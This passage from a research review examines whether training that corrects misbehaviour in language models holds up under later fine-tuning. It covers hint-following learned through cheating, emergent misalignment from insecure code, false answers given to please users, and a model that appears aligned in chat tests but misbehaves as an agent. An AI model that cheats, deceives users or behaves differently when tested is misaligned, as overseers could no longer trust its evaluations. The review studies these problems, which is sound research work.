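| Corrected by GRPO with warm-up | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Corrected by PEARL with warm-up | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

Here PEARL did slow the rise. Over the 18,000 examples, the odds of a misaligned answer grew by about two-thirds after PEARL, doubled after GRPO, and more than quadrupled after supervised training.

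PEARL generates three times as many answers per prompt as GRPO does with the same group size, so He and colleagues also compared versions that generated equal numbers, both without a warm-up. After 18,000 examples, 1.5% of the GRPO model's answers were misaligned (12 of 800), compared with 0.12% of the PEARL model's (1 of 800). Extra computation therefore doesn't explain PEARL's advantage, though these counts are small. Both methods did better than they had with the warm-up, which suggests that the warm-up made this behaviour worse overall.

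PEARL used the same judge, GPT-4o-mini, for its rewards and its main test, so the model might have learned only to score well with that judge. But three other judges also rated PEARL's answers as the least misaligned after further training.

The 6,000 reasoning examples brought back almost none of the broad misalignment. Across five corrected models, the largest rise was one extra bad answer in 800. In the model corrected by supervised training, misalignment fell from 3.6% to 0.9%.

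### The smaller model

The researchers repeated the hint experiment on Qwen3-4B, a model about a fifth the size of GPT-OSS-20B, and two results came out differently.

GRPO failed without a warm-up. The model still followed 74.8% of hints, and its accuracy on questions without hints fell from 46.8% to 25.1%. He and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of variety in the model's answers, which left GRPO without a learning signal. A warm-up gave the model some honest answers to compare and cut hint-following to 1.3%, though accuracy on questions without hints reached only 40.8%. PEARL needed no warm-up, and its model followed 1.6% of hints and had an accuracy of 49.7%.

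A lack of variety is a plausible cause of the collapse, but it may not be the only one. A missing training signal should leave a model roughly unchanged, yet the smaller model became much worse at ordinary questions. GPT-OSS-20B did not collapse, although it also had low accuracy on hinted questions before correction (14%, compared with 9.7% for the smaller model).

Supervised training also beat PEARL on Qwen3-4B when the researchers reintroduced a lot of the cheating data. After 500 examples, both models followed about 7.5% of hints, but after 2,000 the supervised model followed far fewer. He et al. suggest that supervised training works well when its examples can target a specific trigger. But they used the same targeted examples on GPT-OSS-20B, where PEARL was more durable, so some difference between Qwen3-4B and GPT-OSS-20B must also play a part.

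### When the original model changes too

None of these experiments shows whether the reasoning examples revived old learning or would have made any model more likely to follow hints. Harmless fine-tuning can have side effects. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), for example, found that it weakened models' safety training much more than their other learned skills.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested for such side effects. They studied two open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that already tended to follow suggestions such as "I believe the answer is B". They corrected copies of each with four methods that train a model to respond the same way with and without the suggestion. The methods differ in what they match:

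- BCT matches the written answer.
- ACT matches the network's internal activity.
- AttCT matches its attention, meaning how much weight it gives to each part of the prompt.
- RMCT uses reinforcement learning to match how often the model gives the suggested letter.

The researchers then fine-tuned both the corrected and the original models for 125 steps on 2,000 ordinary instructions and answers. The corrected Gemma models had followed between 9% and 26% of wrong suggestions before this training, and they followed between 19% and 36% after it. This rise is not clear evidence of a relapse, because the original Gemma, which nobody had corrected, also rose, from 49% to 59%.

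Gupta and colleagues measured relapse as the share of the original improvement that a model lost. ACT, for example, had lowered Gemma's rate by 24.9 percentage points, and the rate then rose by 8.9 points, a relapse of about 36%. But the original model's rate also rose, by 9.9 points. Subtracting that rise from the corrected model's gives a relapse of about −4%. For all four methods on Gemma, the relapse after this subtraction was within the random variation between training runs.

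### The exception on Llama

The original Llama rose more, from 55.5% to 69.9%. Here, even after the general drift was subtracted, the ACT model seemed to have lost about 16% of its improvement. The loss appeared in all three training runs, but the 95% interval ran from −2% to 35%, so it could be due to chance.

Subtracting percentage points assumes that the harmless training adds the same number of points to every model. It might instead multiply every model's odds by the same factor, which for the original Llama was 1.86. The author calculated what each assumption predicts for the corrected models:

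| Correction | Before | After | Predicted if drift adds points | Predicted if drift multiplies odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 35.0% | 49.2% | 49.4% | 50.1% |
| ACT | 23.6% | 43.4% | 38.0% | 36.5% |
| AttCT | 27.4% | 42.7% | 41.8% | 41.3% |
| RMCT | 4.2% | 19.2% | 18.6% | 7.5% |

ACT rose more than predicted from either points or odds. RMCT rose almost exactly as much as expected in points, but to more than twice the rate expected from odds. Gupta and colleagues likewise report that the ranking depends on the scale, with ACT rising most beyond drift in points and RMCT rising most on a scale based on odds. Neither scale is obviously right, so a method that pushes a behaviour close to zero can appear durable or fragile depending on which scale is used.

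Some relapse also appeared on kinds of suggestion that the correction had not covered. On Gemma, ACT and AttCT lost all of their small improvement on these, a change much larger than the original model's drift. All these estimates are very uncertain, so the Gemma results do not prove that the corrections were durable, only that the rise that first looked like relapse is not evidence of it.

Even a fresh correction did not remove the behaviour everywhere. The training examples always put the suggestion before the question. In each model, ACT removed more than 90% of the errors caused by suggestions in that position, but less than 10% when the suggestion came at the end of the prompt. The researchers then reset a few attention heads, the components that carry a suggestion's influence through the network, to their state without the suggestion. This corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that remained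 after training. The old mechanism was therefore still in use where the correction failed, though the test provides less evidence about the cases where it succeeded.

### Controls for a claim of relapse

To show that further training has revived an old behaviour, researchers need to give the same training to at least two other models.

One comparison is with a model that never had the behaviour. If its rate rises as much as the corrected model's, the further training can produce the behaviour by itself, even if none of the old behaviour survived. In the insecure-code experiment, the corrected supervised model's rate of misalignment rose from 3.8% to 14.8%, while the rate for a model that had never been misaligned rose to 26.5% on the same data. The corrected model acquired the behaviour more slowly, so its rise alone does not show that suppressed misalignment returned.

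This slow relearning is the opposite of savings but, as with Bouton's animals, it doesn't prove that the original learning was erased. Unlike the beginner, the corrected model had previously been misaligned and had received extra safety training. Giving a never-misaligned model the same safety training before training it on the insecure code would show how much of the resistance came from the safety training alone.

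The other comparison is an uncorrected model that had the behaviour. It shows whether the further training makes the behaviour more or less common when there is no correction to undo. Gupta and colleagues used the original Gemma and Llama for this, since both followed suggestions from the start. If the uncorrected model's rate rises, some of the apparent relapse in the corrected model may be general drift. If it falls, the further training may be hiding a relapse, because a corrected model could lose part of its correction and still show no rise.

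He et al. put neither comparison model through their reasoning training. This matters because the training brought even a nearly uncorrected model almost to the level of the corrected ones. The Qwen3-4B model that GRPO had failed to correct followed 74.8% of hints before the reasoning examples and 5.2% after them, while the supervised and PEARL models ended at 4.5% and 4.0%. The corrected models' low final rates are therefore weak evidence that their corrections lasted. The failed model was not a perfect control, because GRPO had damaged it, but the size of the drop suggests that reasoning examples can strongly suppress hint-following.

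The same problem affects the finding that no broad misalignment returned. The supervised model became less misaligned during the reasoning training, so that training may have been suppressing the behaviour while the correction weakened.

For GPT-OSS-20B, the rise from 5.9% to 11.1% might be a return of the trained cheating, or a drift back towards the 26.1% of hints that the model followed before it was trained to cheat. Training the original model on the same reasoning examples would help to distinguish these explanations.

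### Damage that looks like correction

A low rate of misbehaviour can also mean that a model has stopped working properly. He and colleagues tried an older method, gradient ascent, which makes the cheating examples less likely without showing the model what to write instead. On Qwen3-4B it reduced hint-following to 0.6%, but the model then answered only 0.7% of hinted questions correctly. Further fine-tuning can make a damaged model coherent again, and hint-following may then rise simply because the model can give a clear answer.

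Researchers therefore need to track general ability alongside the behaviour. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that does this for emergent misalignment and compares each test with a matched harmless one. They also found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. So if a model's overall rate climbs back to its old level, some of the misbehaviour may be of a new kind.

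Alternatively, any change to the weights might have had the same effect. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) tested this on a model whose measured rate of unsafe answers in Korean had risen by 14 percentage points after fine-tuning on harmless data. Random weight changes of the same size made no detectable difference, so the direction of the change mattered, not only its size.

### Stable under harmless training, quick to return

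A correction can survive harmless training and still leave much of the old learning in place. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) studied two reasoning models that could answer a question correctly but gave a false answer under pressure to please the user. The correction reduced these false answers to between 1% and 5% of test questions. After 100 steps of training on honest answers to related questions, the rates were only 2.2% and 5.8%.

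When the researchers instead gave the corrected models a few examples of the old behaviour, most of it returned at once. To check whether the examples had taught the behaviour from scratch, they gave the same ones to the original models and looked at questions where those models had stayed honest. The original models then gave in on 44% and 31% of these questions, well below the rates in the corrected models, which points to savings. The comparison is imperfect because a model may be harder to sway on questions where it stayed honest in the first place.

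The result therefore depends heavily on the training that follows a correction and on the comparison used. In this experiment, corrected models reacquired the old behaviour faster than the original models acquired it on new questions, but in the insecure-code experiment, corrected models were slower than a model that had never misbehaved. The behaviours and corrections differed in many ways, so the reason for the contrast is unknown.

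### Misbehaviour that standard questions miss

Whether researchers find that misbehaviour has returned also depends on the prompts they test. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless chat examples. The resulting models gave almost no misaligned answers to eight standard questions. When the researchers asked the same questions in a format that resembled the insecure code, the rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41%. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers in that format.

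That is only about one answer in 250, so the harmless examples had suppressed most of the behaviour even there. But its return resembles renewal. He and colleagues' main test also used eight standard questions, so it could have missed misalignment that appears only in code-related contexts.

The way a model is corrected can also make its behaviour differ between contexts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a model that became misaligned after learning to cheat on coding tasks. Safety training on chat-style prompts made its answers look aligned in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when carrying out tasks as an agent.
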